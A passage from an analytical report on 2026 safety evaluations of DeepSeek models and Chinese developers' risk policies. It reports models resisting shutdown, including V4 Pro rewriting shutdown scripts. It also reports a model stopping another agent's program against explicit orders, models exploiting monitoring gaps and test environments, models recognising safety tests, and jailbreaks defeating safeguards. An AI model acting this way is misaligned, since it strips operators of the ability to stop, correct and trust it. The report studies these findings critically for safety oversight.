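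The size of the drop is also a clue to why the model resisted. Fangcun's researchers wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". On this view, the model treats the shutdown as an obstacle to its task and stops doing so once it learns that the user wants the shutdown to go ahead. A model that put its own survival first would have reason to resist in both conditions. The results fit the task-completion explanation better, but they can't rule out self-preservation, since a self-preserving model might also comply because it had noticed the test.

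The fall to 2% is the study's most useful result for operators. They can add the instruction to a downloaded copy of the model at no cost, whereas a guardrail requires extra software. DeepSeek could recommend the instruction in its model cards.

Even 2% is too high for a system that depends on the off switch. If every shutdown had an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 50 shutdowns would be:

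1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

The failures may not be independent, because a model could resist shutdown repeatedly in one unusual situation and never elsewhere. In that case, the failures would be concentrated among a few operators.

The model also stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory during a long task, although Fangcun had told it not to interfere with that program. The shutdown result could charitably be explained by the lack of an instruction to leave the software alone, but in this case the model broke a clear order. The news report describes a single episode, so it shows that the model can do this but not how often it does.

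There is less evidence on deception. Fangcun found that the model could exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks, but AsiaOne gives no rates for either. If "deceptive instructions" means orders to mislead someone, the result shows excessive obedience. That is dangerous if a criminal gives the orders, but it is different from a model deceiving its operator without being told to.

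V4.1 Flash-1017 improved on earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones involving blackmail and access to potentially dangerous tools. Fangcun ran its tests between 4 and 25 October, so it had at most nine days to test the new model after its release. It may have spent the earlier days testing the older models.

### Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro

DeepSeek commissioned a broader assessment from Concordia AI, which published it on 25 November. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek released on 13 August and compares it with the April version, two Chinese open-weight models (Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3) and OpenAI's closed GPT 5.6 Sol. The assessment's five domains were cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

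Four of those domains involve capabilities that DeepSeek left out of its *Nature* supplement on R1. Concordia found V4 Pro less capable in all five than the best closed and open-weight models. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it scored above human baselines on some benchmarks and might help with laboratory troubleshooting or interpreting DNA and protein sequences. In chemistry, it showed extensive knowledge but did not match the strongest models.

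Low capability scores can be misleading if the model refused the tasks or didn't try. Concordia checked its records for refusals and for benchmark questions the model might have seen in training, which makes the scores more credible. But Concordia tested the model only through an API, so the scores don't show how well it would do with a skilled user who had altered its weights.

The biology results are relevant to Dario Amodei's 2025 complaint that DeepSeek's model had no blocks on bioweapons information. Earlier public results had mostly concerned refusals, whereas Concordia also measured what the model could do. The results for V4 Pro are moderately worrying because the model has useful biological knowledge and its safeguards fail under attack, though other downloadable models have more such knowledge. The results don't establish what R1 could do when Amodei made the claim.

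Concordia found that V4 Pro had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over a long period. But it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

The first finding concerns capability and the second concerns propensity. V4 Pro showed a fair tendency to interfere with its shutdown but was poor at the skills that would make it hard to stop by other means. An operator who finds an altered script can still end the process or turn off the machine. This is reassuring about V4 Pro but much less so about its successors, because the same behaviour will become more dangerous if DeepSeek improves the model's abilities without reducing the tendency.

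Concordia found a similar split on manipulation. People could spot the new version's attempts at covert manipulation more easily than the old one's. The new version was also much more likely to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, but it was still clearly behind the other models.

### What the guardrails add

Concordia also attacked the model with adaptive jailbreaks, which change in response to the model's refusals. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the domain. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

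These are points on a safety scale, so a 40-point fall doesn't mean that 40% of attacks succeeded. The two ranges can still be compared if Concordia used the same scale for both. The smallest loss was about 40 points, and the smallest gain from guardrails was 18.2. In the domain with that smallest gain, the guardrails must have left at least this much of the damage in place:

40 − 18.2 = 21.8 points

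The 47.3-point gain in biology could have cancelled most of the loss there, or all of it if biology was among the domains with the smallest losses.

FAR.AI had broken the April version's safeguards in nearly every attempt, and the attacks on the August version confirm that DeepSeek still had a serious problem. Concordia, however, says safety improved substantially between the two versions. Both can be true if the new model refuses more ordinary harmful requests but persistent attacks still get past its safeguards.

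Concordia judged V4 Pro with guardrails to be at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. Without guardrails, the model broke safety rules much more often, as R1 had in DeepSeek's own tests.

Guardrails can lower the rate of shutdown resistance by blocking the model's action or cutting off the exchange, without changing what the model would otherwise have done. The fall from 40% to 12% therefore doesn't show that the model had become more willing to accept shutdown. Concordia's summary doesn't describe the guardrails in enough detail to show how they reduced resistance.

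### What 40% means

| Model and tester | Condition | Interfered with shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash-1017, Fangcun | Warned of shutdown | 39% |
| V4.1 Flash-1017, Fangcun | Told to allow shutdown | 2% |
| V4 Pro 0813, Concordia | No guardrails | 40% |
| V4 Pro 0813, Concordia | With guardrails | 12% |

The similarity between the 39% and the 40% is probably a coincidence, because the groups tested different models in different situations. Fangcun also used DeepSeek's public API, so if DeepSeek ran guardrails there, the closer comparison would be with Concordia's 12%. Together, the results still show that two recent DeepSeek models interfered with shutdown often enough for testers to notice it easily.

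A V4 Pro agent would not resist 40% of all shutdowns. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* that the behaviour appeared in scripted tests and not in live use. Such tests typically combine an unfinished task, a warning of shutdown and access to the shutdown files. Many real agents never have all three. Their operator closes the program, so the model has no chance to react.

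The frequency in real use depends on how often such a chance arises as well as on what the model does with it:

real frequency = (share of sessions with a chance to resist) × (share of those chances taken)

Suppose one session in 1,000 gives an agent the chance to resist shutdown, and the agent takes it 40% of the time. Resistance would occur in four sessions per 10,000, which is rare for one user but would add up to 4,000 cases in a service with ten million sessions. The tests estimate only how often the agent takes the chance. Operators have a good deal of control over how often the chance arises, since they can keep shutdown files where the agent can't edit them.

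Concordia's summary doesn't give the number of relevant cases, so it's unclear how strong the evidence for the guardrails is. With 25 cases, 40% would be ten and 12% would be three, and the exact 95% confidence intervals would overlap, at about 21% to 61% and 3% to 31%. With 100 cases, the intervals would be about 30% to 50% and 6% to 20%, and the guardrails' benefit would be clear.

The published findings also include no shutdown-resistance rate for an American model. Concordia tested GPT 5.6 Sol but left its rate out of the summary, and the reported comparisons from Fangcun's study are with older DeepSeek models. The 40% rate is a reason for DeepSeek to work on the problem, but it isn't evidence that Chinese models resist shutdown more than American ones.

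### When the model recognises the test

Both groups warned about evaluation awareness. Fangcun wrote that V4.1 Flash-1017 often appeared to recognise the tests. Concordia often saw evaluation awareness on some well-known benchmarks, including Shutdown-Resistance and Agentic-Misalignment, which puts an agent in situations where it could harm its employer. The warning therefore applies directly to the shutdown results.

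Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, reported in June 2026 that several Chinese models could detect safety tests and change their behaviour in response. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness. DeepSeek's V4 Pro could also detect the tests.

A score like 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistakes ordinary work for a test. A model that called everything a test would score 100% without being able to tell tests from ordinary work. It would also behave the same way in both settings, so its test results would be quite a good guide to its ordinary behaviour.

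A model that knows it is being tested could resist either less or more than it would in real work, so the true rate could be above or below 40%. It may act more carefully when it thinks someone is watching. But it may also resist more if it decides that the situation is fictional and that altering a script in a pretend office harms nobody, or that the tester expects it to alter the script.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *a* be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. Let *r*₁ be its rate of resistance in those runs and *r*₂ its rate in the others. The tester's result is a mixture of the two:

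measured rate = *a* × *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *r*₂

The rate that matters for ordinary use is closer to *r*₂. Concordia's summary doesn't give *a* for V4 Pro, so suppose that it was 60%, the score Neo Research found for Kimi K2.6. With a measured rate of 40%, the equation becomes:

*r*₂ = (0.40 − 0.60 × *r*₁) / 0.40

| Resistance when the model recognises the test | Resistance when it does not |
|---|---|
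| 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 67% | 0% |

Every row is consistent with the same published 40%. The true rate is therefore unknown, and even the direction of the error is unknown.

The low results are more reliable. If the model recognised 60% of the tests and never resisted in those, Fangcun's 2% would imply a rate of at most 5% in the remaining runs (0.02 ÷ 0.40), and Concordia's 12% would imply at most 30%. If the model recognised 90% of the tests, Fangcun's limit would rise to 20%. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, in which case a tester who searches its written reasoning will underestimate *a*.

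Test awareness also makes improvements over time harder to judge. Both groups found that newer DeepSeek models behaved better than older ones on several tests. Blackmail and shutdown scenarios have been public for some time and may be in newer models' training data, so part of the improvement could come from recognising the scenario. To check this, a tester would need to compare how often each version recognised the test as well as how it behaved.

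Testers could narrow the range by reporting separate resistance rates for runs with and without a mention of a test by the model. This would need no new experiments, since Concordia already reviewed its records for signs of test awareness. The comparison would be imperfect because the scenarios in the two groups may differ in other ways. Researchers could also use the open weights to look inside the model for signs of test recognition, which Concordia could not do through an API.

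One of Concordia's observations is less exposed to this problem because it didn't depend on a staged shutdown. While reviewing the records, Concordia noticed that V4 Pro sometimes searched for answers directly or exploited flaws in the test environment instead of solving the problem normally. It found few exact shortcuts but thought the tendency deserved continued attention. Looking for an easier way to reach a goal resembles Fangcun's account of a model that puts finishing the job ahead of caution.

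### Who paid for the tests

DeepSeek paid for Concordia's assessment. According to Concordia, DeepSeek had no part in designing the tests, running them or interpreting the results, and it did not review, revise or veto the findings. The two sides agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the outcome. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, adds that DeepSeek had agreed not to review, change or block the findings. That agreement is stronger evidence of independence than DeepSeek's not intervening, because a company that kept a veto could leave it unused when the results were good.

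The terms deal with the most obvious ways of buying a favourable result, but they can't remove every incentive. DeepSeek still chose the evaluator, and Concordia, which offers consulting, might want more work from DeepSeek or its competitors. Concordia also wrote its open-weight framework with Z.ai, one of the companies in the comparison. Brian Tse co-wrote both that framework and the V4 Pro assessment.

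There is little sign that these interests softened the report. Concordia published a 40% shutdown figure and large losses under jailbreaks, both of which reflect badly on DeepSeek. But the summary opens with more favourable findings, that V4 Pro is less dangerous than the leading models and much safer than its predecessor. Read alone, this opening gives a better impression than the detailed results support.

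Fangcun received no money or free computing from DeepSeek for its October test, and had only the access any paying customer has. AsiaOne doesn't report who funded the test. The lack of DeepSeek funding removes one conflict of interest, but Fangcun still has commercial reasons to publish, because developers also use it to test their models. Tencent worked with Fangcun and another safety firm, Alice, to test its Hy4 model in November, and a widely reported study of DeepSeek could attract similar work.

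In practice, the two kinds of test had similar limits. Although Concordia's test was commissioned, it went no deeper than the API. Fangcun could choose its subject without DeepSeek's agreement and published within days of finishing. Concordia compared more companies' models and reported results with and without guardrails, which is especially useful for a model that people can download. Since both groups found the same weakness, whether DeepSeek paid for the test probably doesn't explain the result.

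Timing was a larger shortcoming than funding. Concordia published its findings 104 days after DeepSeek released the August version, too late to affect that release, though a week before DeepSeek published its risk policy. Tencent, by contrast, had Hy4 tested before releasing it.

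## DeepSeek's risk policy and its rivals' new measures, October to December 2026

On 3 December 2026, eight days after Concordia AI published its assessment of V4 Pro, DeepSeek posted on its website a 12-page public summary of its internal rules for managing its models' most serious risks. For the first time, the company described conditions under which it would withhold a model's weights. Among its rivals, Moonshot had weakened the hacking skills of a new model in October, and Alibaba and Tencent had recently promised to do something similar.

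DeepSeek soon took the document down. Guancha, a Chinese news site, noticed the removal on 4 December and relied on copies that social media users had saved. Guancha gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have been revising the text, or it may have disliked the reaction, since many developers worried that the company was about to stop publishing weights. Removing the summary doesn't cancel the rules behind it, but it makes it harder for outsiders to hold DeepSeek to them.

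The developers fear broader restrictions than the document contains. DeepSeek opened it by committing to open weights, which it says speed up research, let outsiders inspect models and let users keep their data on their own machines. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes restrictions that apply only when a model reaches the global frontier in particular areas of risk.

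### Four risks and two channels

DeepSeek tests for four kinds of risk: large-scale cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For chemical and biological weapons, it tests whether a model makes any step easier, from designing a weapon to using it. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few very influential decision-makers. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. According to 赵, DeepSeek's definition includes self-copying, self-improvement, deception and seeking power.

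These four areas cover most of what DeepSeek left out of its *Nature* supplement on R1. Nuclear and radiological weapons are still missing, although OpenAI included them in its 2024 assessment of o1.

DeepSeek assesses its online service and its downloadable weights separately, so a model that passes for the website does not automatically pass for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Before publishing weights, DeepSeek must test the model in all four areas without the guardrails that run on its own servers. 刘 reports that this applies to every model DeepSeek plans to release for download, and the other accounts agree, except for Zhidongxi. That Chinese technology site, which has one of the fullest accounts of the document, mentions the requirement only for the middle of three tiers.

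This is probably the most useful rule in the policy. DeepSeek did not publish results for R1 without its guardrail until eight months after releasing the weights. A rule like this would have required it to examine the unguarded model before release.

The rule still does not require a worst-case test. As ChinaTechNews describes it, DeepSeek removes the external filters and retests the model, which leaves the refusal training in place. None of the press accounts mentions a test that also removes the refusal training, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. If a model refuses a weapons question during testing, DeepSeek might not find out what information it could have provided.

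DeepSeek must also estimate risk from its test results. For each kind of harm, it records how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, how much the model adds to existing risk, and how that added risk accumulates. It must repeat its evaluations at important stages of training and deployment and for major updates. DeepSeek had previously published no separate safety results for updates such as R1-0528.

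### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading models available only through a company's service. It then assigns the model a tier in each of the four risk areas, regardless of the model's overall ranking.

| Tier in a risk area | How the model compares | What DeepSeek must do before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
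| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Carry out a red-line analysis, apply safeguards strictly, test without guardrails, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's explicit approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Show through a red-line analysis that the remaining risk is safely below the red line, record the margin internally and get the committee's approval |

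At L2, DeepSeek must also prioritize safeguards that keep working after release. Removing dangerous material from the training data could qualify, but a keyword filter on DeepSeek's own servers does not.

The tier determines how closely DeepSeek examines a model, while the red line is the limit. DeepSeek refers to version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory for its red lines. Guancha reports that the four areas have five kinds of red line between them, and that DeepSeek looks at where the model is running, who poses the threat and what the model enables them to do.

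In a hypothetical case, a small group with no specialist training runs a downloaded copy of a model on its own computers. If the model gave the group a workable route to a biological weapon, it would exceed the risk threshold. The same model might stay below the threshold on DeepSeek's website, where the company can filter answers and close accounts, so it makes sense to approve the two channels separately.

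DeepSeek will not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Its options include pausing, switching to another version of the model or removing the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网. All three apply to what the company releases, whereas two American developers had recently acted earlier, at the training stage. 刘 reports that OpenAI had paused the training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. Withholding weights is a good response to misuse by outsiders, but it does less to prevent loss of control, because a model could copy itself or evade oversight inside the company before anyone downloads it.

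### Illustration: a model that is average except at hacking

The scores below are invented. Higher means more capable, and therefore more dangerous.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 80 | 60 | 80 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 40 | 55 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 45 | 60 | 70 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 35 | 49 | 71 | L1 |
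| Average | 50 | 56 | 74 | Not used |

This model is rated L3 for cyberattacks because it equals the leaders there, although its average is unremarkable and would allow release after an ordinary assessment. One L3 rating is enough to hold back the weights, because anyone who downloads the model also gets its hacking skills. DeepSeek could still offer the model online if it passed the assessment for that channel, or reduce those skills and test again.

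This part of the design is sound. A model can lag less in cyber than it does overall, as GLM-5.2 did, and a single ranking would hide that relative strength, which matters for misuse.

It is difficult to decide whether two models are equal. For example, it is unclear whether the new model would be L2 if it had scored 78 instead of 80, since the two-point difference could be due to chance. The choice of benchmark can matter even more. DeepSeek and CAISI had used different tests on V4 Pro and reached very different verdicts, so an evaluator with some freedom to choose tests can influence which tier a model gets.

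Closed models pose another problem because DeepSeek can use them only through their makers' services, where filters may block dangerous questions. CAISI had the American models' guardrails switched off when it measured how well they could build exploits, but DeepSeek can't expect its competitors to do that for it. If refusals lowered the closed models' scores, a DeepSeek model would reach L3 sooner than it should, though this would at least err on the side of caution.

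### Illustration: V4 Pro 0813

DeepSeek released this version of V4 Pro in August, before it published the policy, so applying the policy to this model is only a trial run. Concordia AI placed the model below the best open-weight models in all five areas it tested. (Concordia counts chemical and biological risks separately, while DeepSeek combines them.) On that evidence, V4 Pro would seem to be L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could publish the weights after an ordinary assessment, without a red-line analysis or an ethics committee vote.

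Yet this is the model that often interfered with its own shutdown in Concordia's tests. Should a model like that get the lightest treatment?

V4 Pro's tier can depend on whether the policy compares models by capability or by risk. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* defines L1 by capability in the relevant area, and 刘 and Guancha also describe a comparison of capability or benchmark performance. Zhidongxi instead describes L1 as having lower risk than the strongest open-weight model. For biological weapons, the two comparisons may give much the same result, because the main question is how much knowledge the model has. For loss of control, they can give different results. V4 Pro was poor at copying itself and acting covertly, which suggests L1. But if it resisted shutdown more often than Kimi K3 or GLM 5.3, a comparison of risk might put it in L2. Concordia's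 summary doesn't give those two models' rates.

DeepSeek's own reasoning supports the broader comparison. The company wrote that risk depends on a model's behaviour, resources and surroundings as well as its abilities, and its evaluators must ask whether a model is inclined to use a dangerous ability. It would make little sense to ignore their answer when choosing a tier. The ordinary assessment might still stop an L1 model that behaved badly enough, but the accounts of the policy don't describe what would count as failing that assessment.

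### When a rival moves the threshold

The tiers are relative, so a model's tier can change even if the model doesn't. Constantin reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, scored 81% on a hacking test on which its predecessor had scored 33%.

Suppose that DeepSeek used this test to set its cyber tier, that each Kimi model was the strongest open-weight model of its day, and that the leading closed models scored 90%. A DeepSeek model that scored 60% would be L2 before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, and would need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. After the release it would be L1 and need neither, so Moonshot would have loosened DeepSeek's rule without either company intending it.

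The defence is that the second model adds little new risk. A criminal who wants help with an attack will use the 81% model, and withholding the 60% model would barely inconvenience them. OpenAI had made a similar comparison before it released gpt-oss. The logic can be written down simply. If *R* is the ability of the strongest open-weight model in some area and *c* is that of the new one, L1 means that *c* < *R*, and so:

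best ability available for download after the release = max(*R*, *c*) = *R*

An L1 release therefore never raises the maximum. If every developer followed DeepSeek's rule, only releases that had passed a red-line analysis would raise it. In practice, a less careful company can also raise it by publishing a stronger model, which raises the L1 limit for every other developer.

I find the defence fairly convincing for a criminal who can choose freely among models, but it leaves out factors that *R* does not measure. A weaker model may be cheaper to run or easier to jailbreak. It may also have far more users, which matters for hijacking and shutdown resistance because those risks don't depend on anyone choosing the model for its dangerous skills. An L1 model might also be over an absolute red line if the strongest open-weight model is already over it. DeepSeek could then release another dangerous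 model without doing the analysis that would have revealed the problem. The company might catch this through its record of accumulated risk, but only if it fills in the record carefully for L1 models and acts on it.

The L3 threshold also moves. As closed models improve, increasingly capable DeepSeek models can still fall in L2, even though a given level of skill at building weapons would be just as dangerous as before. This is less troubling than the drift of L1 because L2 still involves a red-line analysis. However, the explicit ban on publishing without a recorded margin applies only at L3.

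### Who decides, and what outsiders will see

A new AI ethics committee of at least seven members oversees the policy. Its members, including a chair and two vice chairs, come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. The committee approves L2 and L3 releases of weights, reviews major changes to the policy and receives reports on risks and serious incidents.

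The mix of teams should help the committee understand what it is approving, but people whose work depends on releasing models may outnumber those responsible for safety. If each team had one seat, the safety team would hold one of seven. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate safety must be independent of those that manage releases, which protects the test results more than the committee's decision. No account of the policy describes how the committee votes or whether any member can block a release.

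The committee also has a lot to interpret, because DeepSeek relies, according to ChinaTechNews, on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. That is reasonable up to a point, because a fixed score could soon become meaningless as benchmarks go out of date. But it lets a company under commercial pressure decide that a margin is "sufficient", and for L3 models the company records that margin internally. DeepSeek has not promised to publish the full analysis, so outsiders would have to rely most on its word when judging its most capable models.

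However, they should see more than they do now, because DeepSeek says it will publish a model card with a safety statement for every general-purpose model. Zhidongxi reports that the statement will confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy and name the risk areas covered. It will also summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and explain why they support the release.

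If DeepSeek keeps this promise, readers will get some results on release day, which SemiAnalysis found for only about one in a hundred Chinese releases. A summary that said only "The model performed at L1 in all four areas" would count as a result, but readers couldn't check it. A useful card would name the tests and the reference models, and give the scores with and without guardrails.

Zhidongxi reports that DeepSeek's licence and acceptable use terms are to cover the harms in the four risk areas, but ChinaTechNews expects DeepSeek to keep using the permissive MIT License. DeepSeek could add separate terms of use, though these would do little to stop someone who wants to build a weapon. After release, the company will monitor public reports and research about its models and accept reports of problems, which would mainly help it fix the next model.

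Liu doubts whether companies will strictly keep safety promises they wrote themselves when those promises conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek will face that conflict the first time one of its strong models falls into L2 or L3 just as a competitor is about to release a rival model.

### Moonshot's missing training data

Before DeepSeek published anything, Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. According to Constantin, this cut the model's score on the hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

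The removal lowered the model's score from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the share of tasks it failed from 9.5% to 19%. But the predecessor scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain, and Moonshot still released a model much better at hacking than the one it replaced. An attacker can also try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of two would succeed 96% of the time (1 − 0.19² ≈ 0.96), although some tasks are probably beyond the model however often it tries.

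The method still suits open weights better than a server-side filter does. Every copy of the model lacks the skills it did not learn, and a jailbreak cannot restore them. That is especially valuable for K3.1 Pro, whose refusals FAR.AI easily bypassed. Someone with enough computing power could train the missing skills back in from public material, and Moonshot's two scores don't measure how hard that would be. Security teams that use the model for defence also lose some of its help.

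These scores are for a named model, but they come from Moonshot's own test. A government test of K3.1 Pro, like the one done on Kimi K3, would be stronger evidence.

Moonshot's decision could also make DeepSeek's rule stricter. Under the same assumptions as before, a DeepSeek model that scored 85% on the hacking test would be L2 because its score would exceed K3.1 Pro's 81%. If Moonshot had released the 90.5% version, the same model would be L1. Under a policy like DeepSeek's, the developer of the strongest open-weight model therefore affects how much scrutiny the models below it get.

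### Promises from Alibaba and Tencent

Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent each announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of publishing weights. Its short account includes no model names, methods or target scores. Both announcements are promises, and nobody can yet tell how large a reduction the companies intend compared with Moonshot's.

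| Developer | Measure | Published result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data | 81% on a hacking test, down from 90.5%; predecessor 33% | Done, with results from the company's own test |
| DeepSeek | Tiers, tests without guardrails, committee approval and safety statements in model cards | None in the accounts of the policy | Promise about future releases |
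| Alibaba | Will reduce cyberattack ability in advanced models | None in Guancha's account | Promise |
| Tencent | Will reduce cyberattack ability in advanced models | None in Guancha's account | Promise |

DeepSeek's row understates its recent record, because the company had also paid for Concordia's tests of V4 Pro, which produced real results. Tencent, too, had outside firms test Hy4 before releasing it. But testing a model doesn't reduce its abilities, so the Hy4 tests don't show that Tencent has done what it has now promised.

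Alibaba's promise could matter most because its Qwen models are the most downloaded, but it may not cover all of them. The announcement concerns advanced models, while Alibaba also publishes many smaller ones, such as Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose weights it released on 4 December, according to TechNode. Small models are usually worse at hacking, but many more people can run them. Alibaba could show what the measures achieve by publishing scores from before and after, as Moonshot did, preferably on a public test that outsiders can repeat on the weights.

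## What the record implies when these developers aim at general AI

DeepSeek's risk policy lists loss of control as one of four dangers. That danger grows as models become more capable, so it matters whether the companies behind these thinly documented releases want to build better chatbots or general AI.

### What the companies want to build

In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, an undated explainer for users, DeepSeek describes itself as a research team "dedicated to exploring AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's usual name for general AI.

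The evidence for Alibaba and Z.ai is less direct because it is a critic's description, not a quotation from either company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, says in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) that both are racing towards AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), as are DeepSeek and the five American companies in the index.

The index did not include Moonshot. Moonshot calls Kimi K2 "built for agentic intelligence", which describes a product, not the company's ultimate goal. But Kimi K3 has already carried out a full attack on a simulated corporate network, so questions about control apply to Moonshot whatever it hopes to build.

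When a company names AGI as its goal, it is fair to ask how the company would keep such a system under control. The stated goal doesn't show that the company is close to succeeding, since naming it is easy and may attract staff and investors.

### From "not published" to "not done"

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who is president of the Future of Life Institute, believes the companies have no good answer. He told Fortune (2025) that many of them are explicitly chasing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely, which the index's reviewers found "kind of jarring". Applied to the Chinese developers, the argument has four steps:

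1. A company that tries to build general AI needs a plan for keeping it under control.
2. A company with an adequate plan would publish enough of it for outsiders to recognise it.
3. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have published little or nothing of this kind.
4. Therefore, they have no adequate plan.

Good evidence supports the third step. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for about 95% of the Chinese releases it counted, and the grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, were very low.

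| Developer | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B- | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D | C- | F |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | D- | F |

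The second step is the weak one, because tests that were not published may still have been done. In its explainer, DeepSeek says it runs safety assessments and red-team tests and has internal risk-management systems, but it gives no results. The South China Morning Post's unnamed sources also described an evaluation of frontier risks that the company did not publish.

Chinese companies may have more reason than American ones to keep quiet about risks. Chang and Hsiao cite Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore nonprofit, as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk reports partly to help raise money, while a Chinese company that publicises risks may find it harder to win over regulators and investors.

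An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a company has an adequate plan, and then the company publishes nothing. If 90% of companies with such a plan would publish it, the chance that this one has a plan falls to about 4%:

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.04

If only 30% would publish, the chance falls much less, to about 23%:

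(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7) ≈ 0.23

Silence about safety testing therefore counts against a Chinese developer, but less than it would against a company in a country where publishing is normal. Sun's explanation is only partly reassuring, though, because a company that fears the reaction to bad news has the most reason to stay silent when its results are bad.

The grades have the same weakness as the argument. For the 2025 edition, reviewers relied on public material and on survey answers from five of the eight companies. If a company publishes little and doesn't answer the survey, reviewers have almost nothing to grade except its lack of disclosure. DeepSeek's F for safety frameworks also predates its December risk policy, which might have earned a better grade.

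Z.ai has less excuse for silence than the other developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, notes that Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul Commitments, a set of voluntary safety promises, at the 2024 summit. Z.ai also indicated that it was developing a plan for existential risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's full December 2025 report. Seven months later, the institute's reviewers still gave it an F for existential safety.

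The record still supports a weaker conclusion, that nobody outside these companies can tell whether they have an adequate plan. That is a serious problem even if a good plan exists, because outsiders would bear much of the harm if it failed. A company that tests privately may still lack a plan. DeepSeek, for example, might know exactly how often its model resists shutdown but have no idea how to stop it.

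### Eight months behind a moving target

A more relaxed view is that Chinese models trail the best American ones, so even a careless release adds little danger. In their framework for open-weight models, Tse and colleagues apply this reasoning to models well below the frontier. DeepSeek's lightest tier covers models that trail the best downloadable one in a given risk area. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations agrees that Chinese models trail, writing that V4 was "not competitive with frontier U.S. models" and gave no sign that the gap was shrinking. But he was writing about national rivalry and did not conclude that the releases were safe.

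The best argument for this view is that a lag gives defenders a head start. If a closed American model learns to find a certain kind of software flaw, its developer can give defenders supervised access to it. Defenders may then have fixed many of those flaws by the time a downloadable model can find them. This helps in cybersecurity but much less in biology, because a software update can't protect people against a new disease.

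How long the head start lasts depends on the lag, which CAISI put at eight months for V4 Pro. METR, the nonprofit that tested o1, reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. At that pace, a lag of eight months corresponds to a factor of:

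2^(8 / 3.6) ≈ 4.7

Suppose the best closed model can complete tasks that take a person 28 hours, and that the lag and doubling time stay the same.

| Illustration | Best closed model | Best downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 28 hours | 6 hours |
| In 8 months | 131 hours | 28 hours |
| In 16 months | 610 hours | 131 hours |

Today's frontier level becomes available to everyone in eight months, without accounts or guardrails, although the downloadable model never catches up with closed models and the gap in hours keeps widening. If the ability to do 28-hour tasks were enough for some serious harm, the downloadable model would be just as dangerous after closed models had reached 131 hours.

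The factor of 4.7 depends heavily on the estimate of the lag. DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months gives a factor between 1.8 and 3.2. The calculation also combines two measures, because METR used mostly software tasks while CAISI's estimate covered subjects such as science and mathematics. And a model's danger doesn't necessarily increase in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do.

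McGuire thinks that the lag could be growing because American companies use AI to speed up their research, and that tighter export controls could extend it to years. By contrast, DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a "compact" model that is "substantially closing the gap" with the best closed models on agent tasks.

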